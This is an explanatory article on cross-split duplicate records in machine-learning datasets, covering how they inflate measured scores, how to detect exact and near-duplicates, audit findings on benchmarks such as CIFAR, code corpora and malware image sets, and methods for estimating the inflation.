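# Duplicate records shared by training and evaluation data, and how they inflate measured performance

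## What a duplicate across the split is and how it raises a score

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of records, the training set, and score it on another, the evaluation set. The records can be rows of a table, photographs, source files or passages of text. A cross-split duplicate is a record in the evaluation set that has a copy or near-copy in the training set. A model can get such a record right by recalling it, so the score partly measures recall and is usually higher than it would be on new material. Inflation is the measured score minus the score that the same procedure gives without cross-split duplicates.

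### Training sets, test sets and cross-validation

A model learns from the records in its training set and is scored on a separate test set. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, justifies the separation with the extreme case of a model that only repeats the labels of records it has already seen. Such a model scores perfectly on those records but is useless on any others.

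Records held back for testing can't be used for training, which is a problem when the dataset is small. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the dataset into k parts, called folds, trains the model on k − 1 of them, and scores it on the remaining one. The developer repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the k scores.

A test score is meant to estimate performance on records that nobody has collected yet. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) treat the training records as independent draws from some distribution and define the target as the model's expected loss on one further independent draw from the same distribution. They also proved, for ordinary linear regression, that cross-validation tracks the average error of models fitted to many such training sets better than it tracks the error of the one model in hand. Both errors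 are defined on new independent draws, and a test record duplicated in the training set is not one, because its contents are already known from the training set.

Not every repeated record is an error. A table with a few coarse columns will hold identical rows for different people, and the same coincidences will turn up in new data. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) argues that whether duplicates belong in a test set depends on how the model will be used. A code-completion tool works while a developer types, and developers paste duplicated code rather than typing it, so its test set should exclude duplicates. A tool that recovers readable code from scrambled programs will repeatedly process the same bundled libraries, so its test set should include duplicates.

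### Copies, near-copies and records of the same thing

The effect of duplicate records depends on where the copies are. Copies within the training set give some records extra weight while the model learns, which may make the model better or worse, but a clean test set will still measure it fairly. Copies within the test set give some records extra weight in the score, so a record that appears eleven times counts eleven times, whether the model gets it right or wrong. Allamanis found that this effect was mostly random and barely moved the average score of his code-completion model. Copies on both sides of the split, by contrast, mostly raise the score.

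In cross-validation, every record is used for testing once, so two copies anywhere in the dataset become a cross-split duplicate unless both land in the same fold by chance. With five random folds, a record with one other copy has about an 80% chance of being tested on a model that was trained on that copy. With two other copies, the chance that the model was trained on at least one of them is about 96%.

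An exact duplicate is identical to another record apart from trivial differences such as whitespace. A near-duplicate differs slightly but comes from the same underlying item. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, examined CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs, and sorted matching pairs by eye. Their near-duplicates were recoloured, shifted or rescaled versions of the same camera shot. They put pictures with different contents that look the same at first glance in a looser category. The great majority of the matches were near-duplicates, so a search for identical pixels would have missed most matches. Models can also recall near-duplicates easily. Developers routinely train image models on randomly shifted and recoloured versions of each picture, so a recoloured copy in the test set may be close to a version that the model has trained on.

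Identifying near duplicates requires a stated rule, and studies use different ones. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting data-centre hardware from photographs, groups images whose 64-bit fingerprints differ from that of a central image in at most six bits. *Scoring, Not Learning* (Leis and Ma, 2026), a study of 165,769 cheese photographs from the web, computes two such fingerprints per image and counts two images as duplicates if the files are identical or if each fingerprint differs in at most two bits. All the records that a rule links form a duplicate group.

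Different records of one entity are a separate case from duplicates, and no similarity rule reliably detects them. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited public collections of brain scans used to train tumour classifiers. Neighbouring slices through one tumour are distinct images that carry nearly the same evidence. One source collection held 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each, so a random split by image was bound to put slices from the same patients on both sides. This overlap spoils the score as a measure of performance on new patients, but it matches the model's use if the model will only ever see further scans of patients in its training data.

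### Where cross-split duplicates come from

Merging sources is one common cause of duplicates. The largest collection in the brain-scan audit combines three older ones and contains about 83% of the images in one of them, which researchers also use on its own. If a team trains on the merged collection and then reports "external validation" on the older one, roughly four in five of the test images were also in the training data.

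Web scraping produces duplicates even when no one combines datasets. Leis and Ma's search queries returned the same file under two names in one folder, and the same photograph at two resolutions filed under two different cheeses. Code from public repositories also contains duplicates because programmers copy files between projects. Allamanis found that many near-duplicates in one JavaScript collection were successive versions of a single file. Some public image collections also include altered copies of their pictures. *E-Waste-Bench* assigns these copies to the same group as the original.

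In medical and sensor data, overlap between training and evaluation data usually comes from repeated measurement, as when a patient returns for a second scan or a device logs the same machine every minute. The records of one patient or machine can be distinct or nearly identical.

The last cause is oversampling before the split. When one class is rare, developers often add copies or synthetic variants of its records to balance the training data. If they do this before splitting, copies of the same record can land in both training and test data. For example, if 50 of 1,000 records belong to the rare class and are copied until there are 950, each appears 19 times. After a random 80/20 split of the resulting 1,900 records, practically every rare test record has a copy in training, and rare records make up about half of the test set. Synthetic variants cause a milder form of the problem. *Data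 leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) gives the example of SMOTE, which builds new rare-class records by blending existing neighbours. Applied to the whole dataset, it can put information from test records into the training set. Oversampling only the training set, after the split, keeps the copies out of the test set.

These errors are all forms of data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They list eight types under three headings. The first, poor separation of training and test data, covers having no test set, preparing both sets together, selecting features on both together, and duplicates. The second, illegitimate features,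 is a single type, such as using blood-pressure drugs as an input to predict high blood pressure. The third is a test set that does not represent the population of interest, because of wrong time order, dependence between records or biased sampling. In this scheme, plain copies count as duplicates, oversampling before the split as joint preparation, and several scans of one patient as dependence. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, instead sorts leakage by mechanism and puts duplicates and oversampling together under memorization. Kapoor and Narayanan first counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its May 2024 update. That total covers every type of leakage, and only four of the 41 reviews behind it list duplicates as a pitfall.

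### The arithmetic of inflation

Accuracy is the share of test records that a model labels correctly. Call a test record seen if it has a copy in the training data and unseen if it does not, and let c, the contamination rate, be the share of test records that are seen. Accuracy is a plain average over records, so it splits exactly into two parts:

measured score = (1 − c) × score on unseen records + c × score on seen records

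If the score on unseen records stands for what a clean evaluation would have given, subtracting it leaves

inflation = c × (score on seen records − score on unseen records)

Suppose c, the share of test records that also appear in the training data, is 10%, and the model gets 80% of unseen records and 100% of seen records right. Out of 1,000 test records, it gets 720 of the 900 unseen ones and all 100 seen ones right, so its measured accuracy is 82%. The inflation is 2 points, which is 10% of the 20-point gap between its accuracy on seen and unseen records.

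A model can score at most 100% on seen records, so inflation cannot exceed c times the clean error, which is the error rate on unseen records. In the example, that limit is 10% of 20%, or 2 percentage points. For a model that is already right on 99% of unseen records, the same duplicates could add at most 0.1 points. Inflation can therefore be larger on hard tasks than on easy ones.

The same calculation works on real data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a standard archive of time-series datasets, separates the test series that also occur in training from the rest. In the Worms dataset, 10 of 77 test series had an identical copy in the training data. The classifier MiniRocket got all 10 right and 70.1% of the other 67, so the duplicates raised its overall accuracy by 3.9 points, to 74.0%.

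A model can still misclassify test records it saw in training. Leis and Ma split their cheese photographs at random by filename, and 60.5% of the test images then had a pixel-identical copy in training. Their model scored 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the rest, so the duplicates raised its overall score by about 9 points. The inflation may be larger, because the rest could still include resized copies of training images, which would raise the 28.7%. A model can also score lower on seen records than on unseen ones. On the time-series dataset Strawberry, MiniRocket got none of the repeated series right and 98.6% of the others, because some copies carried conflicting labels and no classifier can match both.

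The formula needs the clean error, which is easy to confuse with the error on the full test set. Barz and Denzler report that one network made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with training copies, against 5.3% on the full test set. The 5.3% is lower than the clean error because the full set includes the seen images, so using it would understate the inflation. In the worked example, the same mistake would give 1.8 points instead of 2.

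A harder problem is that the formula assumes the model would have scored the same on seen records as on unseen ones if there had been no copies. If the seen records were easier to begin with, the formula overestimates the effect of recall, and if they were harder, it underestimates it. Vangala and colleagues found near-duplicates in training for 28.8% of the test images in their main collection. Removing those images barely changed balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), which rose by 0.009 on average. The duplicated images may have been somewhat harder than the rest, the short training may have produced little memorization, or the task may have been too easy for recall to add much. The result does show that a large c is not enough to visibly inflate a score.

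Inflation depends on the model as well as the dataset. The value of c is the same for every model on a given split, but models differ in how closely they fit individual training records, so a decision tree and a random forest can gain very different amounts from the same duplicates.

### Why the formula is only a guide for AUC

Many studies of tabular data report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and a completely random classifier has an AUC of 0.5 (Kallus and Zhou, 2019, *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*). AUC is computed over pairs of records, and the two records in a pair can come from different groups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a toy example with six records in two clusters. The AUC is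 1.0 inside one cluster and 0.5 inside the other, but 0.889 over all nine positive–negative pairs. The overall AUC is higher than the clusters' average of 0.75 because it also includes pairs that cross between the clusters.

Their decomposition also applies to seen and unseen records. If c is 10% among both positives and negatives, 81% of the pairs contain two unseen records, 1% contain two seen records, and 18% are mixed. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 for unseen pairs and 1.0 for seen pairs. If the AUC for mixed pairs is halfway between, at 0.90, the total is 0.82, the same as the simple formula gives. But a model that confidently recalls a training record will score it at the very top or bottom of the ranking, which ranks it correctly against almost every unseen record. With mixed pairs at 1.0, the total is 0.838, and the inflation is 3.8 points, nearly twice the formula's 2. The AUCs of the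 seen and unseen groups don't determine the AUC for mixed pairs, so an exact figure requires scoring those pairs as well.

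## Finding duplicates between training and evaluation data

To measure inflation, an auditor first needs a list of the test records that have a copy in the training data. The search usually runs in this order:

1. Normalise the records, so that trivial differences such as whitespace no longer hide a match.
2. Hash every record and compare the hashes to find exact duplicates, once with the label included and once without it.
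3. Search for near-duplicates with a similarity rule that suits the data.
4. Judge a sample of the matched pairs by hand, and change the rule if it matches too much or too little.
5. Merge the matched pairs into duplicate groups.

Normalising and hashing take little compute and work in much the same way for every kind of data. The later steps take judgement, and two careful teams have reported duplicate counts for the same test set that differ by a factor of more than two.

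### Exact matches

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string. Identical records always get the same string, and different records almost never do, so an auditor can find exact duplicates without comparing every pair of records. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, used this method on CICIoT2023, a collection of 46.8 million records of network traffic, most of it from cyberattacks. Tolay dropped the 1,040 rows with missing or infinite values, hashed the 39 feature values of each remaining row, and found 21.1 million distinct rows. The other 54.8% were duplicates of these.

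For a table, normalisation mostly means choosing which columns to compare. A customer number makes every row unique, so the search has to ignore it. Missing values need one fixed placeholder, because many programs treat two missing values as different and would not match rows that share one. Numbers need the same rounding in both files, or 0.3 in one won't match 0.30000001 in the other.

Hashing the model's inputs is also important, because different files can produce the same input. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten collections of images made from computer programs, usually by reading each program's bytes as brightness values. The makers of one collection, MalNet-Tiny, which is built from Android apps, had already deleted apps with identical file hashes. But two app files can contain the same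 code and differ only in a signing certificate, and they then produce the same image. When Larson and Leach hashed the pixels, they found that 14.9% of the test images were identical to a training image, although no file hash occurred twice.

The amount of duplication can depend on how developers represent the records. In MOTIF, another of the ten collections, Larson and Leach found near-duplicates for 2.2% of the programs when they represented each program as a list of measured features, and for 19.7% when they represented each one as an image.

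An auditor should hash each record twice, once with its label and once without, because recalling a training copy helps the model only if the two labels agree. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) audited a table of 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company, which researchers use to practise predicting who will cancel. Roy found 22 duplicate rows with the label included and 40 without it. The difference of 18 is the number of feature combinations shared by customers who left and customers who stayed.

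### Near-duplicates in code, images and text

For code, Allamanis compares the names and values that two files contain:

1. Split each file into tokens, the smallest meaningful units of a program, and keep only identifiers (names of variables and functions) and literals (such as numbers and quoted text). Whitespace, comments and punctuation drop out.
2. Skip files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens.
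3. Build two fingerprints per file: the set of distinct tokens, and a multiset that also records how often each token occurs.
4. Compute the Jaccard similarity of each pair of fingerprints, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that occur in either.
5. Count two files as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.

Two files with 30 distinct tokens each, 27 of them shared, have a set similarity of 27/33, or 0.82, and pass the first threshold. With 26 shared tokens, the similarity is 26/34, or 0.76, and they fail. Allamanis based the thresholds on the defaults of an existing tool, SourcererCC, and on trials with C# code, and found that the results did not depend much on them. The program compared 112,000 JavaScript files in five hours on a 16-core machine. Because the rule works on names, it will miss a copy with most of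 its variables renamed.

Images need a different approach, because shifting a picture by one pixel changes almost every pixel value. Barz and Denzler trained a small neural network on shifted and recoloured versions of the training images, which encourages it to give versions of the same picture similar internal features. These features are a list of numbers that summarises each picture. For every test image they found the training image with the nearest features, then had one person judge the pairs from closest to furthest until 20 in a row showed different pictures. They decided against a fixed distance cut-off because it would have let in many false matches.

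Perceptual hashes, the short image fingerprints that *E-Waste-Bench* uses, take less computation because they need no training. They work well for resized or recompressed copies but badly for scanned paper, because two scans of one page can differ enough in noise and tilt to get different fingerprints. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter and invoice. Besides repeated scans, Larson and Leach wanted to match copies of the same form filled in differently, which a perceptual hash tends to separate.

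They therefore searched in two stages. First they used CLIP, a general-purpose image network, to pick the ten training pages most similar to each test page. Then, for each candidate pair, they counted matching points in the two images and scored the similarity of the text that a character-recognition program read from them. A pair had to have at least 100 matching points and a text similarity of at least 0.2.

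Whether two completed copies of one form count as duplicates is debatable. Larson and Leach argue that a document's type depends mostly on its layout, so training on one copy gives a model what it needs to classify the other. A company that will process only its own recurring forms might reasonably not count them as duplicates.

For text, auditors usually look for runs of tokens that occur in both the test set and the training data. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied how leaked translation tests affect language models, so they first had to remove any existing leaks. They split the test examples and the training text into sub-word tokens (words or fragments of words) and searched for shared runs of eight tokens. They counted an example as contaminated if its longest match covered more than 70% of the tokens in the source sentence or in the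 translation. About 10% of their test examples were already in the training data.

Under this rule, a 20-token sentence needs a match of at least 15 tokens. Kocyigit and colleagues did not normalise the text, so a difference in capitalisation or punctuation can interrupt a match. If a training copy differs from a 20-token test sentence by one token near the middle, the longest unbroken match is ten tokens, and a rule that requires an unbroken match will miss it. The rule also flags an example when only one side matches, such as when the English original is in the training data but its translation is not.

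### How the definition sets the count

Barz and Denzler found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 were duplicates within the test set. They report the total, 3.3%, but only the 286 count towards the contamination rate c, which is 2.9%. For CIFAR-100, the counts are 891 and 104, so c is 8.9%, compared with the reported 10%.

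In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8% of its images. Two images counted as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for differences in zoom, colour, stretch and small shifts, but not rotation.

The two teams also searched differently. Recht and colleagues looked at the ten nearest training images for every test image under each of two similarity measures, while Barz and Denzler looked at one neighbour per test image and stopped early. Barz and Denzler also counted look-alike pictures with different contents, so their definition was not simply stricter. We cannot tell from the two totals how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the search. Recht and colleagues report that most classifiers got 99% to 100% of the 800 images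 they counted right, which suggests that models can recall most of these images.

Changing the matching threshold also changes the measured contamination rate. In MaleVis, one of the malware collections, 38.3% of the test images have a training image with an identical 64-bit fingerprint. If fingerprints may differ in up to four bits, the figure is 50.6%. A contamination rate therefore means little without the matching rule used to calculate it, and an auditor should report the rate at several thresholds.

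### Checking the matches

Judging matched pairs by hand shows the precision of a search, the share of its matches that are real duplicates. Allamanis inspected 100 random matched pairs from each of two code corpora and found that all 200 were real duplicates. Inspecting matches does not measure recall, the share of real duplicates that the search finds, because the missed duplicates are not among the matched pairs.

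Measuring recall requires judging the pairs a rule rejects as well as those it accepts. For the scanned documents, Larson and Leach judged 1,472 candidate pairs from the first stage of their search by hand and found 403 real duplicates. They set the thresholds so that every pair the rule accepted was real, and the rule then found 82.9% of the real duplicates, so their duplicate rates are lower bounds. The true recall is probably below 82.9%, because they measured it only on pairs that passed the first stage, which excluded any copy outside the ten most similar pages.

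Comparing labels is a quicker check. If matched pairs have different labels about as often as random pairs do, the rule is matching unrelated records. Larson and Leach checked seven malware collections this way. On five of them, at most 0.15% of the matched pairs had different labels, against 50% to 99% of random pairs. They treat this share as an upper bound on false matches, but it doesn't count false matches between records of the same class. To cover part of this gap, they also compared the program files behind the pictures in MOTIF, using a distance that is lower for more similar files. The median distance was at most 4 for matched pairs and 280 for other pairs from the same malware family.

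Deleting records because of false matches can hurt model performance. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) ran two automatic duplicate detectors on four real tables and deleted the extra records they flagged. One detector matched records with the same value in a column that should be unique, and the other, ZeroER, used a statistical model of similarity. In 112 comparisons of model performance with and without this cleaning, it helped in 12, hurt in 25 and made no significant difference in 75. ZeroER flagged more records and hurt in 34% of its comparisons, against 11% for the simpler detector. Li and colleagues examined the matches and found that many were false, so the cleaning had deleted useful training records.

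### From pairs to groups

Auditors usually merge pairs into groups by assuming that similarity is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together. Similarity rules do not guarantee this. For example, three files might have 30 distinct tokens each, with A and B sharing 27, B and C sharing 27, and A and C sharing 24. The first two pairs have a set similarity of 0.82, which is above Allamanis's first threshold, but A and C have a similarity of 24/36, or 0.67, which is below it. A long chain of such matches can put quite different records into one group. Allamanis assumed transitivity to speed up the search and found that it did not reduce accuracy.

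Comparing every record in a group with one central record, as *E-Waste-Bench* does, limits chaining. Each record can differ from the central one by at most six bits, so two members of a group can differ by at most twelve. Chaining can make groups too large, which does little harm if they are used only to keep related records on the same side of a split. It matters more if someone keeps one record per group and deletes the rest, or counts a test record as contaminated because a distant member of its group is in the training data.

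### Matching rows that are not copies

In a table with few distinct values, unrelated rows match by chance. All 7,043 customer numbers in the phone-company table are different, so the matching rows that Roy found may well describe different people. Two new customers on the same plan can easily have identical rows, because a customer's total bill in the first month equals the monthly charge.

If a table has n rows and K equally common combinations of values, about n²/(2K) pairs of rows will match by chance. Twenty yes/no columns allow about a million combinations, so 10,000 rows would produce about 48 matching pairs. Real columns are uneven and correlated, which makes chance matches more common, so the formula gives a minimum.

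Separate events can also produce identical rows. About 89% of the rows in CICIoT2023 come from denial-of-service attacks, which typically flood a target with repetitive traffic, so many of the matches that Tolay found are probably separate events, not copies. An auditor can't distinguish the two by hashing and needs a timestamp, a record number or knowledge of how the data was produced. The auditor then has to decide whether new data will contain similar matches when the model is in use.

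Matching rows can also have conflicting labels. In CICIoT2023, 533,528 distinct rows had more than one label, but only 905 of them were labeled as both normal traffic and an attack. The rest were labeled as different kinds of attack, so nearly all the conflicts affect only models that name the kind of attack. Any model that uses only the features gets at least one row wrong for every combination of feature values with conflicting labels. The phone-company table has 18 such combinations, which limits accuracy over the whole table to about 99.74%.

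Conflicts sometimes reveal labeling errors. In Malimg, another of the malware collections, 18.7% of the matched pairs had different labels. All of these pairs were in a single group that contained 106 images labeled as one malware family and 800 labeled as another. Stricter matching did not reduce the share, which was 20.1% among images with identical fingerprints.

Some leaks involve no matching rows, so a search for duplicates misses them. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a table of workouts on Peloton exercise bikes that had no copy in T4, a large collection of tables for training language models. But models could answer the test questions if they knew which day of the week each date fell on, and T4 contained that information in unrelated tables. A search for one date together with its weekday returned 844 records.

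### From duplicates to contamination under a random split

An audit of a whole dataset counts duplicates before anyone splits it, so the auditor still has to work out how many will end up on both sides. Suppose a random split puts a share p of the records into the training set, and take a test record from a duplicate group of m records. Each of its m − 1 copies misses the training set with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability of about (1 − p)^(m−1). The chance that at least one copy is in the training set is therefore about

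1 − (1 − p)^(m−1)

This is approximate because the two sets have fixed sizes, so assigning one record to a set slightly changes the odds for the others. The difference is negligible in any dataset of more than a few hundred records.

With five folds, p is 0.8, and the formula gives the chances quoted earlier, 0.8 for a pair and 0.96 (1 − 0.2²) for a group of three. With ten folds the chances are 0.9 and 0.99, so using more folds raises contamination slightly. With a 50/50 split they are 0.5 and 0.75.

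The contamination rate c for the whole dataset is the share of records in groups of each size, multiplied by the probability that a record in a group of that size has a copy in the training data, and summed over all sizes. If 600 of 10,000 records are in pairs and 300 are in groups of three, then with five folds c is 6% × 0.8 + 3% × 0.96, or about 7.7%. In the same dataset, 9% of records have at least one copy, and 5% are surplus copies, which would be removed if only one record per group were kept. Publications often report only the surplus share, which is usually lower than c.

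If an audit gives only the surplus share d and the number of groups per record g, they are enough to bound the contamination rate c. The share of records with at least one copy is d + g, so c can be no higher than that. If at least a third of the data goes to training, the expected shortfall from this maximum is largest when every group is a pair, where on average 2(1 − p) records per group have no copy in training. So c lies between d + g − 2(1 − p)g and d + g. For CICIoT2023, d is 54.8% and g is 4.0%, so a random 80/20 split would give a contamination rate between 57% and 59%.

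### What audits have found

In 2018, Allamanis published an early set of such measurements for ten collections of code that researchers were using to train models. The builders of these collections had already tried to remove exact copies, so most of the remaining duplicates were near-duplicates. Allamanis calculated the last column for a random split with 60% of the files in training.

| Corpus | Files or functions (thousands) | Surplus copies | Test files with a training copy |
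|---|---|---|---|
| C#-19 | 28.3 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Concode (Java) | 229.3 | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 1,853.7 | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| Java-Small | 79.8 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Java-Large | 1,863.4 | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112.0 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Python-150k | 126.0 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | 105.2 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Python docstrings v2 | 194.6 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Python Autocomplete | 70.4 | 20.3% | 24.5% |

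These figures allow a check on the limits above. For JavaScript-150k, d is 20.7% and g is 7.7%, which puts c between 22% and 28%, and Allamanis's figure is 24.1%. Eight of the ten corpora fall within their limits. The other two, the Java GitHub Corpus and the first version of the Python docstrings, have inconsistent published numbers. Allamanis lists 682,700 duplicate groups for the Java GitHub Corpus. Each group contains at least one surplus file, so at least 37% of the files should be surplus copies, but the published rate is 24.8%. The rates for these two corpora are best left out of any comparison.

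Concode has the highest rate partly because each of its records is a single function, and programmers copy functions more often than whole files. The calculation also assumes that the split is random. When Allamanis used a split of Java-Large that keeps all of a project's files in the same set, 8.9% of the test files had a training copy, down from 24.1%.

The October 2026 audit of RVL-CDIP found that 35.2% of the 40,000 test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The rate is 82% for specifications, 69% for invoices and 62% for questionnaires, which are standardised documents that organisations fill in repeatedly, compared with 7% for emails, 4% for handwritten pages and 2% for file folders. The validation set has almost the same overall rate, 35.4%, so the duplicates come from how the collection was assembled, and another random split would contain about as many.

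Published splits of other benchmarks have similar problems. Larson and Leach found a training copy for 50.6% of the test images in MaleVis, 40.7% in MalNet-Image, 36.2% in MalNet-Tiny and 14.6% in Dumpware10, a collection of memory snapshots of running malware. Dumpware10 has no exact duplicates, so hashing alone would have found none of its copies.

In the time series archive that *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* covers, 17 of the 128 datasets have at least one test series with an identical copy in training. The share of such test series is highest in PowerCons (37%) and Crop (16%). Another 24 datasets have no identical series across the split, but the split handles recordings from the same person or source in a way that is wrong for the task. For 65 datasets, the documentation has too little information about who or what produced each recording to check for this problem.

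## Estimating the inflation in a benchmark that already contains duplicates

A contaminated benchmark supplies only the measured score. To calculate the inflation, the auditor also has to estimate the score without cross-split duplicates. There are four ways to do this:

1. Score the seen and unseen test records separately, and multiply the gap by the contamination rate c.
2. Drop the seen records from the test set and rescore the model on the rest.
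3. Replace the seen records with fresh ones and rescore the model.
4. Remove the copies from the training data, or regroup the split, and train again.

Retraining can take as much compute as the original experiment, while the other methods need only the existing model. The methods rely on different assumptions, and their estimates for the same benchmark can differ by a factor of four.

### Scoring seen and unseen records separately

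*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, the November 2026 audit of the UCR time-series archive, makes this comparison for 20 datasets in which some test series have an identical copy in training. Three of them, including PEMS-SF, come from a sister archive of multivariate series. All the results use the MiniRocket classifier. The last column below is the share of seen series multiplied by the gap in accuracy.

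| Dataset | Test series with a training copy | Accuracy on those series | Accuracy on the rest | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF | 79 of 173 | 100% | 68.1% | 14.6 |
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 99.2% | 72.2% | 4.4 |
| InlineSkate | 6 of 550 | 100% | 47.1% | 0.6 |
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 100% | 99.1% | 0.3 |
| Strawberry | 1 of 370 | 0% | 98.6% | −0.3 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 36.5% | 75.2% | −1.0 |

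The many copies in PowerCons barely raise measured accuracy, because MiniRocket already classifies nearly all the unseen series correctly. On InlineSkate, MiniRocket is far more accurate on copied series than on unseen ones, but only six series have copies.

Conflicting labels reverse the gap on ElectricDevices, as they do on Strawberry. ElectricDevices has 54 duplicate groups with more than one label, while the Strawberry result comes from a single series. An auditor should score seen records with matching labels separately from those with conflicting labels, because recalling the training label raises the score when the labels match and lowers it when they conflict.

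### Dropping the seen records

For accuracy, dropping the seen records gives the same estimate of inflation as multiplying the seen–unseen gap by c. The two methods differ for AUC because dropping the seen records also removes the mixed pairs.

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on the inflation without the model's predictions. Recht and colleagues considered a typical image network with 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, where they had judged 8% of the images to be near-duplicates of training images. If the network gets all the near-duplicates right, its accuracy on the other images is (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 92.4%, and the inflation is 0.6 points. In general, if the published error rate is e and the contamination rate is c, the inflation is at most e × c / (1 − c).

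### Duplicated records are not a random sample

Both calculations are valid only if the seen records would have been about as hard as the others had their copies not been in the training data. This is often doubtful. Barz and Denzler found 59 duplicates among the frogs in CIFAR-10 but only 11 among the cats. In a company's purchasing records, items that recur tend to be more ordinary than items that occur only once.

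*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested models that sort purchases into categories by their descriptions, and its results show how much the estimate can depend on the method. On one dataset, the accuracy of a fine-tuned DistilBERT language model was 54.0% on rows whose text also occurred in training, 29.6% on the others, and 43.8% overall. Dropping the seen rows therefore puts the inflation at 14.2 points. The researchers then regrouped the split so that rows with identical text stayed on the same side, and retrained the model. Its accuracy was 40.4%, which puts the inflation at only 3.4 points.

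Part of the difference is probably because the regrouped test set includes both common and rare items, whereas the unseen rows of the original split mostly contain rare items. But 3.4 points is probably too low, because near-duplicates and shared brand names still appeared on both sides of the regrouped split.

Reweighting by class removes some of this bias. The auditor computes accuracy on unseen records for each class, then averages the results using the class mix of the seen records. Larson and Leach did this for their malware images. On the published split of MalNet-Tiny, the reweighted gap was 22.0 points. Multiplying this by the contamination rate of 36.2% gives an inflation of 8.0 points, close to the 8.4 points they found by retraining on a deduplicated random split. For MaleVis, the same calculation gives 8.0 points, against 6.1 from retraining. Reweighting cannot correct for differences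 within a class, such as when duplicated invoices are simpler than other invoices.

### Replacing the seen records

Replacing the seen records keeps the test set at its original size, which helps when dropping them would leave few records overall or almost none in some classes. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates they found in the CIFAR test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR came from. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and rejected it if it duplicated any of them. They named the new test sets ciFAIR.

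ResNet-110 made no errors on the duplicated CIFAR-10 images. Its error rate on the duplicated CIFAR-100 images was 2.9%, compared with 26.1% on the full CIFAR-100 test set. Barz and Denzler rescored six networks on ciFAIR, and the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 percentage points for CIFAR-100.

The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two networks, whose error rates had been 3.89% and 3.90%, swapped places. Barz and Denzler point out that all six networks were large enough to memorize the whole training set, so the result doesn't show whether a network too small to do so would have moved up.

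Replacing duplicates assumes that the new records are as hard as the old ones would have been without copies. The ciFAIR results give some reason to doubt this. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 577 on the ciFAIR version, which differs in about 325 images. It therefore got at least 51 of the new images wrong, or 16%, compared with 5.4% of the original test images that had no training copy. If Barz and Denzler had dropped the duplicates, they would have estimated an inflation of 0.15 points for this network instead of 0.51. Either the new images are unusually hard or the duplicated ones would have been hard without their copies, and these figures don't show which. The new images may well be harder, because CIFAR's makers had already chosen the images they wanted from the collection.

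An accuracy drop is more likely to overstate the effect of duplicates when someone replaces the whole test set. Recht and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images from Tiny Images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks with 93% accuracy on the original test set scored 8 to 9 points lower on the new one. Near-duplicates explain about 0.6 points of that drop, so attributing all of it to duplicates would overstate their effect more than tenfold. Recht and colleagues ruled out sampling error as the main cause, and retuning one network recovered only half a point. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the networks, although nine students did no worse on the hardest new images than on the hardest old ones.

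### Retraining without the copies

Retraining produces the missing score directly, but removing the copies can also change the training set and the test set in other ways. There are three main versions:

- Remove the copies of test records from the training data and keep the test set as it is.
- Deduplicate the whole dataset and split it again.
- Keep every record, but regroup the folds so that copies always land in the same one.

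Removing training records can weaken a model for reasons unrelated to recall. Allamanis separated the two effects in models of source code. The first column below gives results for a model trained on data with duplicates and tested on files that included copies of training files. The second gives results for the same model after he removed those copies from the test set. The third gives results for a new model he trained after removing the duplicates from both sets.

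| Task (model) | Copies in the test set | Same model, copies dropped | Retrained without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token (small neural network), accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Next token, identifiers only, accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Identifiers in code completion (PHOG), accuracy | 61.4% | 48.9% | 49.1% |
| Method names (code2vec), F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% | 46.0% |
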